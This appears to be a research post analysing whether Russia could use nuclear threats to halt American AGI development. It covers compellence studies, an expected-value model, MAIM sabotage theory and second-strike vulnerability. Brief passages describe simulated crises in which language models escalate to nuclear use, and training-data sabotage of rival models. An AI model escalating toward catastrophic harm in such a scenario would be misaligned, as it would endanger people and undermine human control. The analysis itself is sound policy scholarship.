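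Sechser and Fuhrmann think demands backed by nuclear threats fail because targets don't believe the threats. Using a nuclear weapon would bring an enormous international backlash, so a state would do it only if it had a great deal at stake, and in most disputes it has much less. A state with strong conventional forces can also usually carry out its threats without nuclear weapons. They accept that a nuclear threat could work if the stakes were exceedingly high, the threatening state's conventional forces were too weak, or the state would suffer much less than usual for using nuclear weapons, but they consider such situations very rare.

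Sechser and Fuhrmann's success rates are for states that own nuclear weapons, whether or not those states threatened to use them. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) found a nuclear threat in only six of the 50 demands. Sechser and Fuhrmann are open about this. They wanted to test the common belief that a nuclear arsenal influences every dispute its owner enters, and the other 44 demands are fair cases for that test. But those 44 are little help in predicting what would happen if Putin made an explicit nuclear threat.

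### Crises between nuclear states

By contrast, Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found that the state with more nuclear weapons won crises more often. He divided 20 crises with nuclear-armed states on both sides into 52 dyads, or pairs of opposing states, counting each pair once from each side. He counted a state as winning if it achieved its basic goals. In a later book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he estimated that the state with more nuclear weapons was over ten times more likely to achieve its goals. In his theory, a nuclear crisis is a contest in taking risks, and the state that would suffer less in a nuclear war is willing to take bigger ones.

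In a 2009 study, Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal also used the International Crisis Behavior dataset, but included crises in which only one side had nuclear weapons, for a total of 79 pairs of states in 36 crises. According to Downes and Glaser's summary, Beardsley and Asal found that a nuclear state was more likely to prevail over a state without nuclear weapons, but that the advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had them. If so, Russia's arsenal would give it little or no advantage in a crisis with the United States.

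Beardsley and Asal's result can be consistent with the 16 per cent success rate in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, because a state can win a crisis without compelling anyone. A country that deters an invasion has achieved its goal, and a study of crises can count that as a win, but a dataset of compellent threats leaves it out.

In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins re-analyzed Kroenig's data and found that the link between a larger arsenal and victory did not hold under other reasonable codings and statistical models. Kroenig's original analysis had also considerably understated the uncertainty. Higgins puts more weight on whether a state's weapons can survive an attack than on how many it has.

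In 2023 Fanlo and Sukin, who also reused Kroenig's data, argued that threats from a state with a small arsenal can be more credible than those from a stronger one. A weak state that stays in a crisis with a powerful opponent probably cares a lot about the outcome, because otherwise it would have given in earlier. By that reasoning, the size of Russia's arsenal would not make its threats more believable.

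All of these studies include many crises in which nuclear weapons hardly mattered. A commentator for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that conclusions about nuclear leverage depend on a few key cases, which do not include the Congo or Angola. Downes and Glaser found compellent nuclear threats in only 17 per cent of Kroenig's dyads and 6 per cent of Beardsley and Asal's.

### Ten nuclear demands since 1945

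Downes and Glaser therefore made their own list of nuclear threats. To be included, a case had to involve a demand that an adversary change the status quo and a threat, spoken or implied, to use a nuclear weapon if it refused. An unusual nuclear alert could count as an implied threat. They found ten such threats, in nine disputes, and judged that three had succeeded. They published a later version of the study in June 2026 as *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*.

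| Date | Who threatened whom | Demand | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender | No | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal region | Britain only | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | United States and Britain | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Yes | No |
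| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Yes | Yes |
| June 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Yes | No |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Yes | Yes |
| October 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Soviet Union only | No |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | No | No |
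| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | Stop supporting cross-border terrorism and hand over 20 suspects | Yes | No |

Several of these judgements are debatable. Britain and France called off their attack on Egypt in 1956 after the Soviet prime minister, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to them about "rocket weapons". Sechser and Fuhrmann count Suez among the ten successes of nuclear states. Downes and Glaser count it as a failure, because historians overwhelmingly credit American economic pressure and British leaders do not seem to have worried much about the letter. President Nixon's 1969 alert of American nuclear forces is a poor test of whether nuclear threats work, because he did not link it clearly to Vietnam, which left Soviet leaders unable to tell what he wanted.

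### How to count the Sino-Soviet crisis

The Sino-Soviet border crisis of 1969 shows how much statistical results depend on how studies code a threat's outcome. On 2 March Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao Island in the Ussuri River and killed about thirty men. The Soviet Union feared a larger attack and wanted China to reopen talks on the border. In June it moved nuclear-capable bombers to the Far East, where their crews practised attacking mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities. China still refused to talk. In August Soviet diplomats asked the United States and other governments how they would react to a Soviet nuclear strike on those facilities. The head of the CIA leaked the question, and Chinese leaders came to fear an imminent attack. China then agreed to negotiate, but gave no ground in the talks.

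Kroenig and several others record the Sino-Soviet border crisis as a Soviet success because China returned to negotiations. A researcher who asks instead whether the Soviet Union got a better border settlement will record a failure. Downes and Glaser count two separate threats, one a success and the other a failure. They describe Sechser and Fuhrmann's verdict on the crisis as a "feeble" Soviet victory in one place and as a failure in another, which suggests how borderline the case is.

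With only ten threats on the list, reclassifying one as a success or failure would change the success rate by ten percentage points, without any new historical evidence. Recording the August threat as a failure would cut the rate from 30 to 20 per cent, while counting Suez as a success would instead raise it to 40 per cent. One such decision would hardly matter in a dataset of hundreds of threats.

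### Threats that never enter the data

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the cases researchers can observe are not typical of all cases. Nuclear arsenals may be most effective when no threat has to be made. If a government expects a threat and gives way beforehand, there is no demand or crisis for a dataset to record. Sechser and Fuhrmann acknowledge in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book, that many scholars believe nuclear arsenals have this unspoken influence. If so, the recorded success rate would be too low. But leaders may also keep quiet when they expect a threat to fail, which would make the recorded rate too high.

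A state with nuclear weapons might also use its advantage to ask for more. Suppose it demands a province while a weaker state demands a village, and each succeeds half the time. The nuclear state would gain far more, but comparing success rates would not show this. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for a related problem, that nuclear states might make threats only in the disputes with the highest stakes, and found no sign of it. Critics have questioned how the two scholars measured the stakes.

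Selection continues during a crisis because a government that cares little about the dispute, or is much weaker, will usually give in early. By the time anyone makes a nuclear threat, the remaining opponents tend to be well matched and determined. Downes and Glaser therefore argue that arsenals and interests no longer predict who will win, and that what each side does during the crisis to show its determination matters more.

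The exception is a surprise threat, where the target had no chance to take nuclear weapons into account. Four of the ten threats were surprises, and two of those succeeded, compared with one of the other six. The two successful surprise threats were against Japan, which did not know the atomic bomb existed, and against the Soviet Union over Cuba, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the argument that surprise helps a state with a large nuclear advantage.

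Downes and Glaser doubt that they have missed many silent successes. They think a nuclear threat is plausible only over something important, and other people would notice if a government gave that up. The government would also do better to wait, since the threat might never come and it could still concede if it did. This argument is convincing for AGI as a whole, because the United States could hardly abandon the field unnoticed. It is less convincing for small concessions. If an American president quietly dropped a plan to use AI to track Russian submarines, historians might not find out for decades.

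### What the findings mean for Russia

Even if Kroenig is right about nuclear superiority, it is unclear which country his result would favour today. Russia has more warheads in total and the United States has more strategic ones, so either could count as superior depending on which weapons a researcher includes. His explanation also depends on one side expecting to suffer much less than the other in a nuclear war, which neither country can expect. Downes and Glaser argue that once each side can destroy everything the other values, extra warheads give no meaningful bargaining advantage.

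Sechser and Fuhrmann's theory is more favourable to Russia than their success rates suggest. Two of their rare exceptions, very high stakes and inadequate conventional forces, could apply to a Russian leader who believed that American AGI would destroy his state. Russia could damage some data centres with conventional missiles, but it could not force the United States to give up AGI that way. However, carrying out a nuclear threat would be more dangerous for Russia than for the threatening state in almost any dispute in their data, because the United States could destroy Russia in return.

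A demand that Washington halt AGI development would try to compel a nuclear peer to stop an activity inside its own borders. None of the ten threats closely resembles that. In eight of them at least one target had nuclear weapons, but the demands were mostly about troops or missiles abroad, a war or a disputed border. India's demand in 2001–02 comes closest, because it included that Pakistan stop supporting terrorist groups. But India was responding to an attack on its parliament, whereas an American company training a model would not have attacked Russia. India won some superficial promises that Pakistan's president soon walked back.

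The Soviet threat to China in 1969 is similar in another respect, in that the possible target was a technology programme on the other country's territory. But the Soviet Union demanded border talks, not the closure of China's nuclear facilities. It also believed it could destroy China's small arsenal in a first strike, which Russia could not expect to do to the United States.

Three successes in ten threats therefore do not mean that a Russian threat over AGI would have a 30 per cent chance of success. Only two of the eight threats against nuclear-armed targets succeeded, those over Cuba and the Chinese border, and in both cases the threatening state had many more nuclear weapons than its target. The Cuban success was also partly a bargain, in which President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Moscow would probably also have to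 offer something in return for American limits on AI.

Surprise is probably the best reason to think a Russian threat might still work. American companies did not expect a nuclear crisis when they started working towards AGI, so an ultimatum could force Washington to reconsider risks it had ignored. Because the two arsenals are so evenly matched, Downes and Glaser would expect the surprise to work by showing that Russia cared more than Washington had realised. The United States might then accept some limits on military AI, but it would be less likely to give up AGI, since it also has a great deal at stake.

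A Russian warning against an AI attack on its nuclear command system would be deterrence, so the success rates for compellent threats do not apply to it. Downes and Glaser note that empirical studies have found that deterrence succeeds more often than compellence.

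## When would a lagging nuclear power threaten?

Nuclear threats since 1945 are a limited guide to threats over AGI, because no government made them to stop a technology that might leave its own arsenal useless. A state that expected its arsenal to become useless might take larger risks than the Soviet Union took over Berlin. How reasonable that expectation is depends mainly on whether AGI could keep Russia from retaliating after a nuclear attack.

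### The closing window

The case for expecting threats from a lagging nuclear power has four steps:

1. AGI may give its owner decisive power over every other country.
2. A state that cannot build AGI in time will be at the owner's mercy.
3. Nuclear weapons are the strongest means that state still has of influencing the owner.
4. AGI may eventually defeat those weapons too, so the state has to make its threat before then.

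*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions the first step. It suggests that decisive power may come from being far ahead of everyone else, and that a country with a slightly better system than its rival's may gain little from it. This is little reassurance for Russia, which is already far behind and has too few chips to make full use of a stolen model.

The United States could try to reassure Russia by promising not to use AGI against it. But an American president with overwhelming power could break that promise without facing consequences, and Russian leaders would know this in advance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible when the leading state cannot credibly promise restraint.

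Governments have wanted to stop a rival before it grew too strong. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. The precedents also fit Russia poorly, because in each the stronger country would have attacked a rival that had not yet built a nuclear arsenal. Russia would be weaker than its target, which could destroy it.

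The fourth step matters most, because Russia has a reason to act early only if its leaders think their weapons will stop working. If AGI could not defeat Russia's nuclear forces, Russia could wait to see what the United States demanded and then threaten to fight if the demand was intolerable. That would be deterrence, and much easier to believe than a threat of war over a research project.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

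The theory of MAIM comes from the same paper by Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and two technology executives. They argue that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Since each government can foresee this, the threat of sabotage should deter any of them from racing ahead alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this situation already exists.

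*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of increasingly severe actions. The mildest is espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data so that a model turns out worse than its developers expected. Next are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then physical attacks on the buildings. The most severe are "broader hostilities", in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI or climbs an existing escalation ladder. Between Russia and the United States, that ladder ends in nuclear war.

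Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to work because large AI projects are hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies could still get in. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so a developer might not realise that a failure was sabotage.

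MAIM supports the idea that a lagging state would interfere, but makes nuclear threats look less necessary. A government that can secretly damage a training run has little reason to start by threatening nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues think even physical attacks on data centres are probably unnecessary. On their account, Russia's nuclear weapons would mainly serve to make the United States hesitate to retaliate for sabotage.

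### Critics and defenders of MAIM

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the theory into three claims and gives his own probability for each. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the country that might attack:

- China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
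- If so, China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- The United States would then back down and not risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would slow AI development by six months or more. The figures are one researcher's judgement and are not about Russia. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

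A Russian nuclear threat would account for only a small part of any such probability. Delaney's list of possible attacks runs from hacking to nuclear strikes on AI facilities and nuclear explosions high above the United States, and he thinks each kind is much less likely than the milder ones before it. The electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion could wreck electronics across the country and might set AI back by years. Such an explosion might kill few people directly, but Washington would still have to treat it as a nuclear attack on the whole country.

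Critics of MAIM say AI development has no clear red line. A nuclear attack is a single event, but a company can add chips and train slightly larger models month after month without giving a rival an obvious moment to act. They also think fear of escalation would deter an attacker, and that the United States might continue training by spreading the work over many sites or moving it underground.

Defenders of MAIM answer that a vague red line can still deter. NATO has not said exactly when its members would shoot down a Russian drone, yet Russia would probably send more drones if it knew none would be shot down. An attacker could also show where its limits are by starting with small acts of sabotage. This is a fairly good defence of MAIM as a theory of sabotage, but it is less useful to a government making nuclear threats, because no government can safely show where its red line is by starting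 with a small nuclear strike.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more doubtful that a state would go to war. War is one of their three risks, along with a rival winning the race and humans losing control of AI, but they point out that superintelligence is still theoretical and that politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They add that cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed country over an activity that looks harmless.

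But Rendall and colleagues do not rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Their doubts about war rest partly on leaders not taking superintelligence seriously, so those doubts would weaken as AI became more impressive.

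### A simple model

Simple algebra shows which of these disagreements matter most to a state deciding whether to threaten. Suppose Russia demands that the United States stop an AGI programme. Let *q* be the chance that the United States yields, and *B* the loss that Russia avoids if it does. If the United States refuses, there is a chance *e* that the crisis leads to nuclear war, in which Russia suffers a loss *N*. Otherwise Russia backs down and suffers a loss *R* from embarrassment and reduced credibility. *B*, *N* and *R* are all measured relative to what would happen if Russia made no threat.

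The threat pays on average if

*qB* > (1 − *q*)[*eN* + (1 − *e*)*R*]

The left side is the expected gain from success, and the right side is the expected loss from failure. With illustrative values of *N* = 1000, *R* = 5 and *e* = 0.02, the part in square brackets is 20 + 4.9, or 24.9. The threat is then worth making only when *q* is above about 0.33 if *B* is 50, or above about 0.71 if *B* is 10.

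Nuclear war accounts for 20 of the 24.9, even though its probability is only 2 per cent. The size of *B* also matters a great deal. Three of the ten nuclear demands since 1945 in Downes and Glaser's list succeeded. That success rate would fall just short of what Russia needs in the more favourable case and far short in the other, though none of those demands was much like this one.

The next table shows how the required value of *q* changes with the risk of war.

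| Chance that defiance leads to nuclear war (*e*) | *q* needed if *B* = 10 | *q* needed if *B* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.68 |

If Washington knew that defiance carried almost no risk of war, it would have almost no reason to yield. A threat with *e* close to zero would therefore have *q* close to zero too, even though the table seems to favour very safe threats. Russia could raise *q* by putting its forces on alert or moving warheads out of storage, but that would also raise *e*. Raising the risk of war from 2 to 10 per cent would help Russia only if the extra danger made Washington much more likely to give in.

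In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. Russia might therefore prevail despite its weakness in AI. But the United States would also care a great deal about AGI, and could keep accepting more risk.

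A credible threat can also make the other side escalate instead of yielding. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises played out by language models. The match in which both sides' threats were most credible, between two copies of Claude, reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and was over by the seventh. It was one of the fastest matches in the tournament. The behavior of language models is very weak evidence of what Putin or an American president would do, but the match illustrates how raising *e* could fail to raise *q*.

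The model simplifies by treating each country as one person with fixed preferences and by allowing only complete success or failure, when a real crisis might end in a compromise. It also leaves out less drastic options such as sabotage, which might be better than a threat even when a threat is better than doing nothing.

### How much Russia would lose

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, explain why *B* depends on Russia's ability to retaliate. If nuclear deterrence survives, a country that loses the AGI race can still protect its own territory. It would lose influence abroad, because the owner of AGI could win proxy wars and give its friends much better weapons. Russia might lose its hold over several neighbours, a serious loss, but one it could survive. If deterrence does not survive, the owner could demand tribute or annex whatever it liked. The two values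 of *B* in the example, 10 and 50, roughly represent these two outcomes.

In an interview recorded in November 2025 with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment lists three ways to defeat a second-strike capability. The attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, disable the command network, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever was left. An attacker might combine a first strike with missile defence, as Soviet leaders feared in the 1980s.

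**Submarines.** *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives reasons to worry that submarines could be found and tracked. In some conditions, radar satellites can detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites with lasers might spot even a stationary one down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow each submarine continuously, if AI enabled them to operate on their own.

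Lalwani's colleague Sam Winter-Levy thinks physics makes submarines much harder to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the ocean is enormous and noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A navy can also create false targets by playing recordings of a submarine underwater. He was talking mainly about American submarines. Russia has only 13 missile submarines, so an attacker would have fewer to find, and any in port would be easy targets. But they carry an average of about 54 deployed warheads each, so a single survivor could destroy many American cities. Fearon also mentions a suggestion that Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal, where no foreign navy could follow them.

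Russia's truck-mounted missiles are probably more vulnerable. The United States may already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at finding patterns in such data. Russian crews have traditionally hidden by moving at night or under cloud, but radar satellites work in both. Lalwani and Winter-Levy point to simple countermeasures, such as decoy trucks, netting over roads and faster launchers. In a crisis Russia could also attack the satellites, although the United States might take that as the start of a war.

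Russia cannot hide missiles in silos, so it protects them mainly by being able to launch them as soon as it detects an attack. Pimpale notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory can travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which leaves Russia very little time to decide whether to launch.

**Command systems.** Lalwani and Winter-Levy think a cyberattack is perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. Even AI cannot help a missile reach a bunker 700 metres underground, but the bunker depends on networks to send out orders. Fearon replies that a government can disconnect its most important systems from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes. He also thinks a cyberattack would disable command systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Russia has backup rockets for sending launch codes, and reportedly still has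 Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system meant to pass on launch authority if an attack cuts off the leadership. An AI attack seems more likely to confuse Russia's warning systems than to block every route for sending an order.

Pimpale argues that AI could make missile defence affordable. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while Russia's costs stayed the same, the defender could afford to put tens of thousands of them in orbit. He thinks AI could reduce the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

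Pimpale's own figures suggest that a tenfold fall in costs is optimistic. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for about 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper parts and factory work. Pimpale argues that parts are expensive mainly because of engineering and testing, and gives the example of a satellite sensor that sells for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. That may be true of specialised sensors but not of rocket fuel or metal.

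Russia could also get around a missile shield. Fearon mentions missiles that change course unpredictably, decoys, and nuclear devices smuggled into the country in advance. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no interceptor in space can stop. It apparently did so in part because it was worried about American missile defences.

### Almost disarmed is not disarmed

An attacker would need all these methods to work on the same day, without ever having tested them together. A first strike that stopped 95 per cent of the roughly 1,600 warheads Russia has deployed on missiles would leave about 80. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success, because there would be no real data to base the estimate on. A president would then have to trust that estimate enough to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons.

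Fearon has the better argument about whether an attack could completely disarm Russia. Pimpale shows how each part of Russia's arsenal could become more vulnerable, but he does not show that an attacker could be confident of destroying all of it. Enough Russian weapons would probably survive to make an unprovoked American attack extremely risky.

The more serious danger is a temporary vulnerability. Winter-Levy thinks the important question is whether AI improves faster than other countries can adapt. Crews can put up nets and build decoys quickly, but *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first American Columbia-class submarine will take from 2020 to 2031 to build. Russia's newest missile submarines take about eight years each. If several decades of military progress happened in two or three years, Russia could be exposed before its new submarines were ready.

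AI would also help Russia hide its nuclear forces. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes underwater drones that imitate the sound of a missile submarine and fake images that hackers insert into satellite data. Russia could do some of this with weaker AI than the attacker has, since making a convincing decoy may be easier than being certain that a target is real.

Russian leaders' beliefs may matter more than whether any of this works. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect from AI, regardless of what it can do. Russian officials already worried about American missile defences that could stop only a small part of their arsenal. They might act as if *B* were closer to 50, even if Fearon is right that it is closer to 10.

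### Knowing when to act

A lagging nuclear power can time its threat to a closing window only if it can tell that the window is closing. In 1949 the United States and Britain detected a Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters carried by aircraft, yet some senior American officials still refused to believe it. Modern War Institute doubts that intelligence agencies will have a comparable way to detect superintelligence, and expects people to recognise it gradually.

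Winter-Levy points out that some military uses of AI would be almost invisible. The United States could become much better at finding Russian launchers by running new software on images it already collects. Russia would be more likely to notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors, but those would take longer to deploy than the software.

Russian leaders might fail to notice when their forces became vulnerable, or they might believe an American company's exaggerated claim and start a nuclear crisis over a system that could not find their submarines. A cautious leader who knew about both dangers would probably prefer to improve his own forces first, because that would help in either case and would not require him to guess when they would become vulnerable.

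### Checking that the other side has stopped

Even if Washington agreed to stop, Moscow would need to know whether it had actually stopped. In the model, a false promise is worth nothing to Russia. If only half of American promises to halt were genuine, the expected value of *B* would fall from 50 to 25, and the required *q* would rise from about 0.33 to about 0.50.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. AI's civilian and military uses are so similar and closely connected that inspectors could not tell them apart without looking into a country's economic and military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site was following the rules, though they call this speculative. Moscow would also have to trust that no one else had tampered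 with the AI inspector.

Limits on particular weapons would be easier to check than a promise to stop AGI. Pimpale suggests a treaty that caps satellite constellations or missile interceptors, both of which other countries can observe. Russia would gain more from such a cap than from an unverifiable promise, because the cap would directly address the danger to its nuclear forces. Pimpale doubts that a leading country would sign a treaty that benefited only the laggard, so Russia would have to offer something in return, perhaps limits on its own new weapons.

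### Believing in a suicidal threat

A nuclear attack on the United States would be suicidal for Russia, so it would be hard to believe a threat to launch one deliberately unless an American company stopped training a model. Russia could instead threaten to make a crisis more dangerous, for example by raising alert levels, which would expose both sides to an accident or a misunderstanding. This threat only requires others to believe that Putin might lose control of events, not that he would choose to die.

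Automating the launch decision would be a more extreme way to make the danger believable. Goldstein and Salib think that states afraid of AGI might adopt "dead hand" systems, which would launch nuclear weapons automatically unless someone regularly cancelled the order. Rendall and colleagues also think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. A dead hand would do more to deter an attack on Russia than to stop an American company from training a model, because Russia would still have to connect the launch to the company's work. It would also increase the chance of a nuclear war that nobody wanted.

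Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over Russia on the matters Moscow cares about most, such as its territory and the survival of its government. This is good evidence that nuclear weapons protect a weak state from coercion. It doesn't show that a weak state can use them to coerce a strong one, because the strong state has nuclear weapons and vital interests of its own.

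### A state that expects to lose everything

People who take the threat more seriously reply that Russian leaders would see little more to lose from nuclear war if they thought AGI would destroy their state anyway.

The model supports this. In the original example, Russia loses 50 from AGI and another 1000 from nuclear war, for a total of 1050. If its leaders instead expected to lose 950 from AGI (*B*), a war with the same total loss would add only 100 (*N*). With the same 2 per cent risk of war, the threat would be worthwhile even if its chance of success were just 0.7 per cent.

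In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models the race itself. Two players compete to deploy AGI, a failure by either would ruin both, and the player who comes second gets almost nothing. In this model, each player faces the shared disaster whether it waits or deploys, so the size of the disaster does not affect its decision. Both may therefore rush to deploy even when they expect a bad outcome.

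Tan's result does not apply directly to nuclear threats. Russia would be exposed to an American AGI that went out of control whether or not it made a threat, which could raise *B*. But it would risk this particular nuclear war only if it started the crisis. The harm from that war therefore counts against making a threat, and it becomes unimportant only if Russia's leaders are nearly certain that making no threat would be just as disastrous.

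That is a very demanding belief. Leaders would have to think that AGI was coming soon, that it would defeat their nuclear forces, that the United States would then use its power to destroy their state, and that neither sabotage nor better defences nor a bargain could prevent it. Putin has publicly moved away from even the first part of this belief, saying that owning the newest AI guarantees very little. Leaders would also have to reach this conclusion while their arsenal still worked. If they did, their desperation would make them willing to threaten and make Washington more likely to believe them.

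The United States could make this belief less likely by limiting what its AI can do to Russia. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines technical ways to do this. An AI system that refused to take part in a nuclear first strike would have to recognise one, and someone could trick it. A system that refused to operate in certain places would be easier to build and check, because it would only have to know where it was. The United States could also make its AI systems or weapons degrade automatically if there were credible evidence that it had broken its promise. American engineers could still train a new system without the restriction. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that detecting such a system should also trigger the penalty, but Russia or someone else would still have to be able to find it.

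## Russia compared with China and North Korea

Like Russia, China and North Korea might come to see an American AGI as a disaster. China can certainly hit the United States with nuclear missiles and North Korea probably can, and both have reasons to fear American power. Russia is probably the most likely of the three to use its arsenal as leverage over AGI. China may have more to lose than Russia, but it can do much more in response without nuclear threats. North Korea readily makes such threats but has almost no stake in who builds the best AI.

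| | Russia | China | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it strike the United States and survive the reply? | Could destroy the country, but would not survive a full reply | Could destroy many cities, but would not survive a full reply | Might hit a few cities, and would not survive |
| How much would it lose from a US lead in AGI? | A great deal | A great deal, perhaps the most | Little economically, but possibly its deterrent |
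| What can it do other than threaten? | A fair amount, mostly with other countries' help | The most: compete, negotiate, restrict exports, spy | Little except hacking |
| Has it made nuclear threats before? | Hundreds of signals since 2022 | Few | Many, often explicit |
| Do its leaders take AGI seriously? | Mixed signs | As a risk, yes, but they don't seem set on racing to superintelligence | Interest in military AI, no clear sign about AGI |

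For Russia, the last row is the hardest to judge. Sber's head, Gref, expects AGI around 2030. On 26 November, according to Vedomosti, Putin said that AI agents would replace mid-level specialists in some fields in the foreseeable future, but he also played down the value of owning the newest models. A week earlier in Shenzhen, according to Prime, he claimed that Russia had "global advantages" in AI, pointing to Russian companies that work in many countries. He does not sound as if he thinks AGI will soon decide Russia's fate, though he would have reasons to hide that belief.

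### China

According to Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, China is second in AI and close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. That belief gives China a good reason not to make nuclear threats, because a crisis that stopped American AI development would probably stop China's too.

Delaney thought China would probably expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, but gives two more reasons for restraint. China might count on copying American advances quickly, perhaps by stealing a model's weights. Influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear determined to race to build it. But leaders who don't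 expect superintelligence could panic if an American company suddenly seemed close to building it.

China's arsenal is much smaller than Russia's but growing quickly. SIPRI estimated in 2025 that China had at least 600 warheads, about a seventh of Russia's current stockpile. Ozimek reports that the Pentagon projects 1,000 by the end of the decade. China has also begun regular submarine patrols with nuclear weapons on board, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). Six hundred warheads are already enough to make an American president extremely cautious. But China would be better able to survive a first strike in 2030 than it is now, which gives it another reason to wait.

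Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and in 2024 its officials urged the other nuclear powers to promise the same. Nobody can verify such a promise, and a government that expected to lose everything might break it. Still, the promise makes a nuclear threat over AGI harder for Beijing than for Moscow, because Xi would have to abandon a policy that China has held for six decades. Putin could make the threat without contradicting anything he has said about first use.

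China's record fits the policy fairly well. A Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, told foreign reporters in 2005 that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States attacked it in a war over Taiwan, but he called this his personal view. Delaney notes that China has also issued many "final warnings" on other matters without following through, so Washington might think a Chinese threat over AI was a bluff.

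### The US–China talks on AI

China can also raise its fears in talks with the US. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the world's "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). The previous official talks were in May 2024 (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

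On 20 September Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng agreed on an "incident line" for warning each other about AI accidents, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Trump and Xi confirmed it in Washington later that week. The American side called the new forum the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

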